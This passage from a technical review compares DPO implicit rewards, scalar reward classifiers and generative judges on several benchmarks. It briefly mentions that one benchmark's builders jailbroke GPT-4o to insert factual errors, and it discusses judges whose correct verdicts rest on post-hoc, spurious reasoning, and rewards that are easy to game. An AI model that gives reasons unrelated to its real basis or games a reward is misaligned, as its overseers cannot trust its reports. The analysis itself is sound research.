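The classifiers are ahead on every version of UltraFeedback, as the theory implies, but the table is weaker evidence that implicit rewards are more fragile. Paraphrasing hurt both about equally, with classifiers losing 6.5 points and DPO 6.7. Translation replaces nearly every token, so it should hurt a token-dependent scorer most, yet the classifiers lost 10.7 points in French and DPO only 3.0. DPO had less to lose because it started closer to chance. But translation also took away a larger share of the classifiers' lead over chance,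 while paraphrasing took away a larger share of DPO's.

Razin and colleagues argue that unused UltraFeedback pairs already amount to a mild change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different tokens. That would explain why the gap appears before any paraphrasing, but not why translation narrows it.

Their best evidence outside the stock-phrase test comes from a second round of training, this time on mathematics. After training on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, the classifiers and the implicit rewards both scored 97% on unused pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, which covers the same subject in different wording, the classifiers scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The DPO policies trained on chat had scored 73.7% on the same test set, 22.2 points higher than those trained on mathematics.

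The group also varied the learning rate and β for one 8-billion-parameter model, and the pattern held. A classifier that averaged the representations of all the answer's tokens behaved like an ordinary one, as did the variant that uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Both results fit the idea that the weakness comes from computing the score from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

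### Where implicit rewards come out ahead

On the three mathematics and code sets in the table, implicit rewards average 72.0% and classifiers average 62.1%. Razin and colleagues report this difference but leave explaining it to later work.

Most of the classifiers' lead comes from RewardBench mathematics, where the result is hard to interpret because each chosen answer is a reference solution written by a person and each rejected one is a faulty solution written by a language model. A scorer can therefore do well by telling human writing from model writing, without checking the mathematics. The two families tie on RewardMATH.

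DPO's lead on code is more convincing. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so a model can't rely much on style or length to pick the better response. DPO led by 7.6 points after training on chat and by 13.6 after training on mathematics.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for implicit rewards. The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and is designed to keep style from giving away the right answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the correct and incorrect answers. The main exception is the harmful answers in the safety part, which came from an uncensored Llama model. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

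Each answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed Markdown version. Pairing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these. The chosen answer is more elaborate in another three, which are easy for a scorer biased toward elaborate answers, and the rejected answer is more elaborate in the last three, which are hard for such a scorer. Skywork's first Llama-3.1-8B classifier, the best model overall, scores 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones.

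One of their examples is very close to a one-word violation. The correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A Llama-based classifier scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Liu and colleagues compared 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, pairing each classifier with a DPO model trained on the same preference dataset.

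| Training data | DPO with reference model | Classifier | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

With its reference model, DPO wins on all four datasets, by 3.8 points on average. Each figure comes from a single trained model and has no error bar, but the consistency across datasets is still meaningful evidence that DPO does better.

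It is less clear what DPO is better at, because the published comparison gives only overall averages, with no breakdown by subject or difficulty. A scorer that judged only style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong, averaging about 50% on mismatched styles. A scorer with weaker style preferences therefore gets a higher average even if it is no better at spotting errors. DPO's lead could come from weaker style preferences or from better error detection.

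### Is generating harder than verifying?

A popular explanation for weak implicit rewards is that DPO trains the model on a harder task. A classifier only has to distinguish good answers from bad ones, but a DPO policy also writes answers, so raising the reward of a correct answer means making the policy more likely to write it. If writing correct answers is harder than recognizing them, implicit rewards should be less accurate than classifiers.

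Razin and colleagues prove that the second step doesn't follow. The implicit reward measures a change in probability, so a correct answer can score well and still be very improbable. A policy can score every correct answer δ above every incorrect one without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 55 when β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could rank answers perfectly while writing a correct one at most 55 times in a billion.

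The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit rewards scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the classifiers. The DPO policies produced no valid routes when asked to write their own.

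*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at an ICML 2025 workshop, defends the popular explanation. It argues that writing good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that DPO learns the first task directly. It also reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit a classifier's, and attributes inefficient learning to a large vocabulary with many rare tokens.

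The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The theorem guarantees that a good policy of the required kind exists, but not that training finds it as easily as it finds a good scoring head. The workshop paper claims that the policy is harder to fit. Training did succeed in the Hamiltonian experiment, but only on one artificial task. So the strong version of the explanation, that an implicit reward can verify only what its policy can write, is false, but a weaker version, that the DPO objective is harder to learn, could still be true.

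The workshop paper's proposed fix is also consistent with both accounts. It removes the log-softmax, which turns the output layer's raw scores into log-probabilities. That would reduce the formula for ρ to 1[a = b]. Raising the score of "sure" would then no longer lower the score of "certainly", though with frozen representations it still wouldn't raise it. An improvement could therefore come from easier learning or from less competition between synonyms.

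*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (ICLR) gives another reason for the gap. DPO can only learn rewards that the policy can express with some setting of its parameters. If the reward behind people's preferences isn't one of these, DPO learns a substitute that depends heavily on which pairs are in the data and can reverse the order of two answers. Larger models can presumably express more rewards, so this problem should shrink with size.

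### What the reference model contributes

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model explains DPO's advantage on RM-Bench, because without it, average accuracy over their four datasets drops from 59.6% to 50.1%.

Length alone could cause most of that drop, because total log-probability favors short answers. Short chat answers on RM-Bench average 40 tokens and detailed ones at least 350, so the short answer will nearly always score higher, whether or not it is correct. Six of the nine comparisons per prompt mix styles, and a scorer that favors short answers this strongly averages about 50% on them, regardless of what else it has learned. The drop shows that summed log-probabilities need some correction for length, but it does little to explain why the corrected score beats a classifier, which never needed that correction.

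The drop on Chat Hard that Lambert and colleagues measured without the reference model doesn't extend to every section of RewardBench. Averaged over the same 14 DPO models (the caption of their table counts ten), the changes were:

| RewardBench section | Average change without the reference model |
|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 |
| Chat Hard | −20.8 |
| Safety | −28.3 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 |

The Chat figure hides a split. Three Qwen1.5 models gained between 25 and 36 points, and the other eleven all lost.

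Performance on reasoning holds up without the reference model because a language model's probabilities alone already capture much of the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A bug in otherwise normal code is usually an unlikely token, so the policy can penalize it without comparison to a reference model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports a similar exception for implicit rewards that score an answer step by step. When the reference was an already strong model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving it out at scoring time did not hurt performance.

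Correcting a DPO-trained model's score for length doesn't always make up for leaving out the reference model. *SimPO* (2024) points to evidence that DPO-trained models order preference pairs about as well as chance when the score is the average log-probability per token. SimPO addresses this by training with that average as the reward.

Razin and colleagues trained a version of the implicit reward without a reference model, rather than removing the reference model after training, and compared it with classifiers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The implicit reward still did worse on reworded chat answers and as well or better on mathematics and code. The reference model therefore doesn't seem to cause the differences between DPO and classifiers, although most existing DPO models need it for scoring.

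### What could reconcile the results

Missing reference models can't explain the disagreement, since the main comparison in each of the three studies included the right one.

The type of shift probably doesn't explain DPO's advantage on RM-Bench, unless the Tulu 2.5 models behave very differently from an older DPO model of the same size, Tulu 2 DPO 13B. Razin and colleagues found that DPO did better on code, while classifiers did better on unfamiliar chat and summaries. Mathematics and code make up half of RM-Bench's average, but the older model scores only 51.4% on mathematics and 51.8% on code. It scores higher on chat (66.4%) and safety (85.4%).

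Model size might play a part. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the classifiers' average lead on unfamiliar data fell from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B, and the Tulu models have 13 billion parameters. Extending that trend in a straight line would put DPO ahead at that size. However, the gap was 3.2 points with Mistral-7B, so the trend comes from only one pair of models. None of the three groups compared several sizes above 8 billion parameters.

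The best candidate explanation for the different results is where the test answers come from. Most preference datasets pair answers from different language models, and a classifier trained on them can learn which style tends to win. This helps on other datasets of the same kind, which Lin and colleagues used for most of their tests. Most RM-Bench pairs come from one model, and style favors the worse answer in as many comparisons as it favors the better one. If classifiers learn style preferences more readily than implicit rewards do, that would explain both results. The hard and easy scores of the matched Tulu models would test this, but Liu and colleagues report only the averages.

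Differences in training add further uncertainty to the comparison, even when the data is the same. Lambert and colleagues point out that developers usually train classifiers for one pass over the data and DPO models for more. Classifier training also lacks DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### What each result implies for a one-word violation

None of these experiments isolates criterion-following, where the right choice depends mainly on an explicit constraint such as a banned word. Lin and colleagues mostly measured agreement with general preferences, Razin and colleagues changed wording and subject, and RM-Bench tests factual errors, faulty solutions and safety.

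The nearest matched evidence is a small table in which Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, including Chat Hard.

| Training data | DPO on Chat Hard | Classifier on Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 39.1 | 46.6 |

DPO leads on two of the three datasets, and the averages are 41.4% and 40.9%, but all six scores are below chance. The DPO scores are exact multiples of 1/128, so the researchers may have scored only 128 of the 456 pairs. If so, even the seven-point gaps could be noise.

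The formulas do allow some predictions. For example, a prompt might ask for a sentence about Jupiter without the word "huge". The compliant answer is "Jupiter is a vast planet made of gas", and the violating one has "huge" in place of "vast". The words before the swap contribute the same amount to both implicit rewards and cancel, so the gap comes from the swapped word and any effect it has on the words after it. If training lowered the probability of "huge" from 0.20 to 0.10 and raised that of "vast" from 0.05 to 0.06, and the later words make no difference, then with β = 0.1 the compliant answer's implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × (ln 1.2 − ln 0.5), or about 0.09.

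A classifier has to detect the violation from one hidden representation of the whole answer. Because the two sentences are nearly identical, they may get nearly identical scores, such as 4.48 and 4.47 in the Schrödinger's cat example.

According to the token-cue theory, an implicit reward should react to the swapped word, but it will react in the right direction only if training taught the policy to avoid that word after such an instruction. If the banned word never came up in training, the implicit reward would have little basis for penalizing it. A classifier is more likely to judge new words correctly, provided that the base model's representation encodes that the answer broke a rule.

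If implicit DPO rewards trail classifiers because generating is harder than verifying, the gap should depend on the constraint. The two should perform similarly when the constraint is to avoid one word, which is easy to do. Classifiers should do better when it is to avoid the letter u throughout an answer, which is hard to do but easy to check.

On unfamiliar datasets, classifiers appear to lead implicit DPO rewards by about three points when the training pairs contain few explicit constraints, and to roughly tie with them when the pairs contain many. On RM-Bench, however, DPO appears to lead by about four points as long as the reference model is available.

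The code results also favor DPO, since those pairs often differ by a token or two. But a bug is usually an improbable token, while a banned word is often the most natural one to write. Scoring by plain probabilities would penalize the bug but favor the banned word, so success on code is weak evidence that an implicit reward would penalize a banned word like "huge".

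## The case that generative judges follow criteria better

A scalar classifier learns what counts as a good answer from its training pairs, and that standard stays fixed after training. A generative judge can take the standard as text each time it scores an answer. This difference is the first argument for judges. The other two are that a judge can check an answer against a criterion piece by piece and that it can reason before giving a verdict.

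Yu and colleagues argue that a classifier's standard is hard to change. A company that decides it wants shorter answers has to collect new preference pairs and retrain the classifier, whereas with a model that follows written principles, it only has to write a new sentence. They compare this to instruction-following, which let a single language model take on new tasks without separate training for each.

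Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricBench* that a single score is opaque and can let a model reward polish over substance. They favor rubrics, which are lists of small yes-or-no checks. For instance, a request to explain blockchain to grandparents implies a check that the answer avoids jargon.

Reasoning should matter most for constraints that involve counting. To check that an answer has three sections, for example, a judge can list the sections and count them, while a classifier has to determine the number in a single pass over the text.

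### How IF-RewardBench decides which answer is better

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, ACL 2026) tests these ideas in detail. The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers. Some constraints are easy to count, such as writing a 15-line poem, and others concern tone or role, such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 come with a system prompt, a set of standing rules that takes priority over the user's message.

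Each answer has a label for each constraint. When an instruction came with a checking script, the script produced the label. For the rest, Wen and colleagues recruited 22 college students. Two of them labeled each answer independently, and a third person resolved disagreements. In a later round of checks, annotators agreed with 95% of the final labels.

The rule for turning labels into preferences is strict. Let j be 1 if an answer follows constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. Answer v beats answer u only if

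j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one

Suppose a prompt asks for under 100 words, no jargon and a question at the end. Answer A meets the first two constraints, B meets only the word limit, and C meets only the request for a closing question. A beats B because it meets the word limit and also avoids jargon. A doesn't beat C, although it meets more constraints, because C has the closing question that A lacks. The benchmark contains no preference between A and C, so nobody has to weigh the closing question against the other two constraints.

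Other controls remove cues unrelated to the constraints. For each instruction, a single language model wrote all the answers. Reviewers discarded pairs in which the losing answer was better in another way, such as writing quality, and kept 71.2% of the candidate pairs. The winning answer is longer in 49.35% of the remaining pairs, so preferring longer answers does not help.

### Overall rankings

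In the main comparison, each scorer ranks all the answers to an instruction. Classifiers rank them by score. Judges compare every pair of answers, and Wen and colleagues convert the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. They measure how well each ranking matches the labeled preferences with Kendall correlation, which is −1 for a reversed order, 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that about 75% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.1 means 55%.

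The last column of the table belongs to a separate task, in which judges received a checklist of the constraints.

| Model | Kind | Overall ranking | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Prompted judge | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted judge | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | Prompted judge | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted judge | 0.178 | 0.356 |
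| GLM-4.5-Air | Prompted judge | 0.148 | 0.308 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 0.133 | not run |
| Qwen-3-32B | Prompted judge | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 0.124 | not run |
| LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B | Classifier | 0.081 | not run |
| RRM-32B | Trained judge | 0.072 | not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Trained judge | 0.052 | not run |
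| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Classifier | 0.050 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 0.048 | 0.181 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Classifier | 0.040 | not run |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Trained judge | 0.020 | not run |

Prompted judges take the top six places in the table, which includes no DPO models. Gemini-3-Flash orders about 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 57% for Skywork's classifier.

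Some of this lead may arise because the judges were prompted to put instruction-following first and to ignore length. Wen and colleagues describe no equivalent instruction for the classifiers, which presumably scored general quality as they had learned it. Supporters of judges could fairly reply that the ability to take such instructions is the judges' whole advantage.

### What the checklist adds

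In the checklist task, a judge gets one answer and a list of the constraints. It writes an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each constraint, and the answer's score is the share it passes. All nine judges in the table do better this way, with Llama-3.3-70B improving from 0.054 to 0.238. The two proprietary models gain about 0.06, while the open ones gain between 0.11 and 0.18. This difference would make sense if weaker judges have trouble finding the constraints in a long instruction, since the checklist supplies them.

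However, the checklist both splits the task into parts and gives the judge a list of those parts that people have corrected. RubricBench helps separate these two effects. On its 1,147 pairs, ordinary judges choose correctly about 40% to 47% of the time. Systems that write their own rubric before judging reach about 58%, and replacing that rubric with one written by people adds about 27 points, so having the right criteria improves accuracy more than splitting the task does.

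Ordinary judges score low on RubricBench partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept many because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and others because judge models had reasoned badly about them. The three classifiers they tested scored between 47% and 50%.

Even with a checklist, judges miss many violations. The answers in IF-RewardBench follow 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge could reach that accuracy by approving everything. A better measure is the F1 score for violations, which combines the share of real violations that a judge catches with the share of the violations it reports that are real. People score 0.744 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.681, but Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.335 and Qwen-2.5-72B 0.251. Judges also do worse on style and role-play constraints than on numbers and formatting.

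The checklist matters less when the aim is to pick one good answer. Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions, generated eight answers to each, and measured what share of the constraints was met by the answer each scorer ranked highest. Eight of the 12 judges did better without the checklist. GLM-4.6's picks met 83.7% of constraints without it and 81.7% with it. Ties are a likely reason, because a judge that passes several answers on every constraint can't rank them, and Wen and colleagues then averaged over the tied answers. Comparing answers in pairs usually produces a single winner.

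The differences in this test were also small. GPT-5-mini's picks met the most constraints, 85.7%, and the Skywork classifier's met 81.7%. The picks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose overall rankings on IF-RewardBench have zero correlation with the labels, still met 79.6%.

### What thinking adds

Many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning before replying, and users can switch this off. Without this reasoning, GLM-4.6 falls from 0.422 to 0.284 on the checklist task but only from 0.270 to 0.253 on overall ranking. Qwen-3-32B falls by about 0.03 on the checklist task and 0.02 on overall ranking. Reasoning therefore helps GLM-4.6 mainly when there are specific constraints to verify. The comparison probably understates the value of reasoning, because the prompts still ask for a written explanation when reasoning is off.

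Without thinking, GLM-4.6's overall score is still nearly twice that of the best classifier, so thinking doesn't account for its lead. Majority voting is another way to use more computation, and with a vote over seven judgments GLM-4.6 reaches 0.484 on the checklist task and 0.304 on overall ranking.

### Writing out a verdict is not enough

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier ranks answers better than two prompted judges about nine times its size, Llama-3.3-70B (0.054) and Qwen-2.5-72B (0.048). Within the Llama series, the Skywork classifier scores 0.133, compared with 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompted as a judge, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama classifier scores more than twice as high as the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On multi-turn instructions, these two classifiers beat all but the top four prompted judges.

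The trained judges are a bigger problem for the argument. They are built for evaluation and write out their reasoning, yet they score between 0.020 and 0.072, and their average is lower than the classifiers'. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model with the same number of parameters as RRM-32B and RM-R1, scores 0.178 with only a prompt. RewardBench 2 lists LMUnit as a judge, while Wen and colleagues list it as a classifier. Counting it as a judge would raise the trained judges' best score only to 0.081.

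Prompted judges also fail in a way that has little to do with checking. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a test in which the system prompt conflicts with the user's message and should take precedence. Wen and colleagues ran 16 scorers on these items, and 14 had negative correlations. GLM-4.6 had the worst, at −0.568.

One of these items asks for a blog post about writing skills. The system prompt requires three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user wants five bullets marked with dashes, two sections and no capitalized words. Gemini-3-Flash correctly identified the conflicts and which answer satisfied each set of rules, but it chose the answer that followed the user when the correct choice was the one that followed the system prompt.

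These conflicts lower most scores but don't explain the classifier's lead over the two large judges. If the published figures are plain averages over instructions, removing the conflicting items would raise the Skywork classifier's score to about 0.18 and Llama-3.3-70B's to about 0.08.

Only a few strong generative judges therefore have an advantage on IF-RewardBench. Weaker judges write verdicts in the same format but score lower than a small classifier.

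### RABench: the principle as a separate input

Unlike IF-RewardBench, which places its constraints in the conversation, RABench supplies the criterion separately. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for the benchmark. They took only the prompts from RewardBench, not the original answers or labels. Ten language models, some with only about a billion parameters, were instructed to follow the principle when writing new answers.

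Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm searched for the longest ordering that enough of the models supported, for example three of the four. Two people reviewed each ranking, and only those that both accepted were kept. These rankings contain 31,806 pairs.

Yu and colleagues tested three classifiers, five prompted judges and their own trained judge, RewardAnything-8B. They left out judges that compare answers two at a time, because long lists would have required too many comparisons.

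| Model | Kind | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 82.5 | 0.65 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained judge | 81.9 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted judge | 80.7 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 72.8 | 0.60 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Classifier | 71.4 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 71.3 | 0.53 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Classifier | 64.8 | 0.30 |
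| GPT-4.1 Nano | Prompted judge | 64.3 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Classifier | 63.0 | 0.26 |

The best judges again lead by a wide margin, and the weaker ones' scores overlap with the classifiers'. FsfairX ties with Qwen3-8B on accuracy and beats GPT-4.1 Nano by seven points.

The equal accuracy of FsfairX and Qwen3-8B may make the classifier look better than it is relative to the judge. When no answers are tied, accuracy and Kendall correlation nearly determine each other. Ordering 71.4% of pairs correctly gives a correlation of 0.43, which matches FsfairX's, but Qwen3-8B's correlation of 0.53 would normally go with an accuracy of about 76%. Perhaps some of Qwen3-8B's outputs were incomplete and counted as errors only in the accuracy figure.

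FsfairX's score also doesn't show that it used the principles. Stronger models probably write better answers and follow principles more closely, so a classifier that recognizes good writing should beat chance even if it ignores the principle. Running the classifiers without the principle would settle this, but Yu and colleagues report no such test.

The labels favor some of the judges. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped produce the correct rankings and were then scored against them. RewardAnything was trained on labels that Yu and colleagues produced in much the same way. Human review limits this bias, but the reviewers could only accept or reject a finished ranking.

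The experiments on RewardAnything avoid most of these problems because they compare versions of one model. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and used about 4,000 examples built on the other 150 principles. In each training step, the model wrote several evaluations of the same list of answers and received a higher reward for those closer to the consensus. Swapping a very good answer with a bad one lowered the reward more than swapping two of similar quality.

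| Version of the 8B judge | RABench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| Reasoning switched off when scoring | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |
| Principles removed from training and scoring | 67.4 |
| Trained to imitate the correct evaluations | 62.3 |

Removing the principles lowers the score by 14.5 points and removing the reasoning lowers it by 8, which supports both parts of the case for judges. The loss from removing reasoning may be inflated, since the model was trained with reasoning and then tested without it. But generating evaluations as text does not guarantee good performance. The version in the last row also does this and learned from the same data, yet it does worse than the untrained model and all three classifiers.

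Yu and colleagues also checked whether rewording the principle changes the results. They used the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. RewardAnything got 82.5% right when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when length could break ties. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and accuracy equal weight. Naming several goals without ranking them sometimes worked less well than a vague request for good responses. The performance of a judge that takes its criterion from a user therefore depends on how well the user writes it.

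### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

All the scores above measure whether a judge picks the right answer. The argument for generative judges also assumes that they pick it because of the criteria they write about. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

To compare two answers, A and B, Chen and colleagues' judge writes its own list of criteria, marks each one as favoring A, favoring B or tied, and then gives a final verdict. They first trained it to imitate 20,000 evaluations from a much larger Qwen model, then used reinforcement learning. In one version, the only reward was for a correct final verdict.

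The results were tested on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences. A language model turned those explanations into reference criteria and matched the judge's criteria against them.

| Training | Final verdicts correct (%) | Single criteria correct (%) | Match with human criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 58.62 | 30.18 |
| Imitation, then reward for verdicts only | 74.93 | 54.28 | 27.43 |
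| Full method (STEP-GRM) | 76.68 | 65.75 | 35.25 |

Rewarding judges only for their final verdicts improved those verdicts but made their judgments on individual criteria worse. Suppose a judge lists five criteria, of which three favor A, one favors B and one is a tie. If it picks A from an overall impression and then marks all five in A's favor, it gets two criteria wrong but still earns the full reward, so nothing in training pushes it to assess each criterion separately.

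STEP-GRM adds that pressure with a second, smaller model called a probe. The probe sees the prompt, the two answers and one criterion, but not the judge's other marks or its final verdict. The judge's reward becomes

R = R_verdict + R_criteria + 0.2 · R_format

where R_criteria is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree. In the example above, a perfect probe would give the judge that marked everything for A only 0.6 on this term. The probe's weights stay frozen, so it can't drift toward the judge's habits.

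Another part of training helps the judge choose better criteria. The model reassesses its own evaluation after being shown a reference rubric, and training favors the choices that the rubric supports. The probe and the rubric improve different things. With the probe alone, accuracy on single criteria is 63.37%, but the match with human criteria stays at 28.76%. The rubric alone raises the match to 32.47%, but accuracy on single criteria is only 56.45%.

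The drop from 58.62% to 54.28% calls for some caution because the percentages cover only criteria that match a human one, and the two versions of the judge wrote different criteria, so the sets being compared differ somewhat. The figures also have no error bars. However, the judge's agreement with the probe fell sharply during training when Chen and colleagues tracked that agreement without rewarding it, which is consistent with the drop.

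*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had already found a similar effect with other Qwen models. Training on verdicts alone reduced the share of human reasons that a judge recovered from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams include Alibaba researchers, both used HelpSteer3, and Chen and colleagues adopted the earlier team's evaluation method.

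In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asked for ads with a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the human annotators, but its stated reasons were that this answer had "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and that the other did not mention the limit. The other answer's actual fault was that its ads were too long, which the larger o3 model identified. o3-mini's reasoning would have favored the overlong ads if they had carried the heading instead.

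*R-Align* (2026) calls a right verdict with faulty reasoning "spurious correctness", which happens easily in comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often pick the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique, but rarely solve a mathematics problem through invalid steps. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, far fewer than the possible answers to a mathematics problem, and a model can often choose correctly by following any cue that tends to accompany the better answer.

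A judge's correct choice is therefore weak evidence that it checked the criterion. It may have relied on the same surface cues as a classifier and added an explanation afterward. Such a judge will choose correctly only when the compliant answer also looks better. Supervising the reasons seems to help. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, then used that judge to train another model, the second model's creative writing score rose from 62.0% to 69.1%. They attribute the gain partly to prompts with required elements and strict word limits, where a reward based only on verdicts is easier to game.

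Verdict-only training could also help explain why trained judges do so badly on IF-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues cite RM-R1 and RRM as judges that rely mainly on this kind of supervision. Wen and colleagues did not score those judges' base models, so their results can't show whether the training lowered the scores or the base models were already weak.

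## Do training data and base model explain the order?

Generative judges average 53.2% on Precise IF, the explicit-constraint part of RewardBench 2, and classifiers average 44.5%. Differences in base model and training data alone could produce that gap.

The table of leading models makes this suspicion reasonable. Skywork developed seven of its 15 classifiers. The six judges come from three companies, and each is either proprietary or has at least 70 billion parameters, while eight of the classifiers have 8 billion or fewer. The original RewardBench had a similar problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. (This is a different Liu from the first author of RM-Bench.)

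A single base model can shift a family's average. The four classifiers that score lowest on Precise IF (35.0 to 40.3) are the only four in the table built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. All four score above 91 on Safety and on Focus, so they aren't weak in general. Without them, the classifiers' average rises to 47.0 and the judges' lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 6.1.

### About 120 classifiers with the same scoring head

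Malik and colleagues trained about 120 classifiers, all with the Bradley-Terry loss. They varied the base model, the preference data, the number of epochs (one to three) and the learning rate (three values).

The training data came from two collections. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs of answers from many language models, and GPT-4o chose the winner of each pair. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Some classifiers were trained on one collection and some on both.

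The base models included Llama 3.1 Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and several versions of Tulu 3. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model as Llama 3.1 Instruct, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning (RL). The "Tulu 3 8B DPO" row below is for a classifier with a scoring head attached to a DPO-trained model, not an implicit DPO reward.

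| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.9 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 33.1 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 35.0 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 41.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 32.5 | not reported | 36.9 |

The effect of the base model depends on the training data. When trained on Tulu data alone, the Llama classifier beats the Qwen classifier by 13.1 points, or 21 of the 160 prompts. When trained on both collections, they tie, because combining the data raises Qwen's score by 12.5 points but does not raise Llama's.

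Size doesn't make up for the choice of base model. On Precise IF, the 70-billion-parameter classifier built on Tulu 3 SFT scores 36.9, while an 8-billion-parameter one built on Llama Instruct scores 44.4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct classifier also scores lower than the 8-billion-parameter one on Precise IF, although it leads by 3.3 points on the whole benchmark. Malik and colleagues tried fewer training settings at 70 billion parameters, so the large models may not have reached their best.

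Training settings matter about as much as anything in the table. Nine runs used Tulu 3 8B SFT and the Tulu data and differed in learning rate and number of epochs. Their Precise IF scores range from 31.2 to 41.2, which is wider than the gap between the family averages. (The paper's table of these runs has its column headings out of order, but the rows can be matched to the main results.)

Each cell above also shows the score of one selected model, apparently the one with the best overall average. With Tulu data, Qwen scored 38.1 on Precise IF after one epoch and 31.9 after two. The table shows 31.9 because the two-epoch model's overall average was 0.3 points higher. With the one-epoch model, Qwen's gain from combining the datasets would have been half as large. Differences of five or six points between cells are therefore weak evidence.

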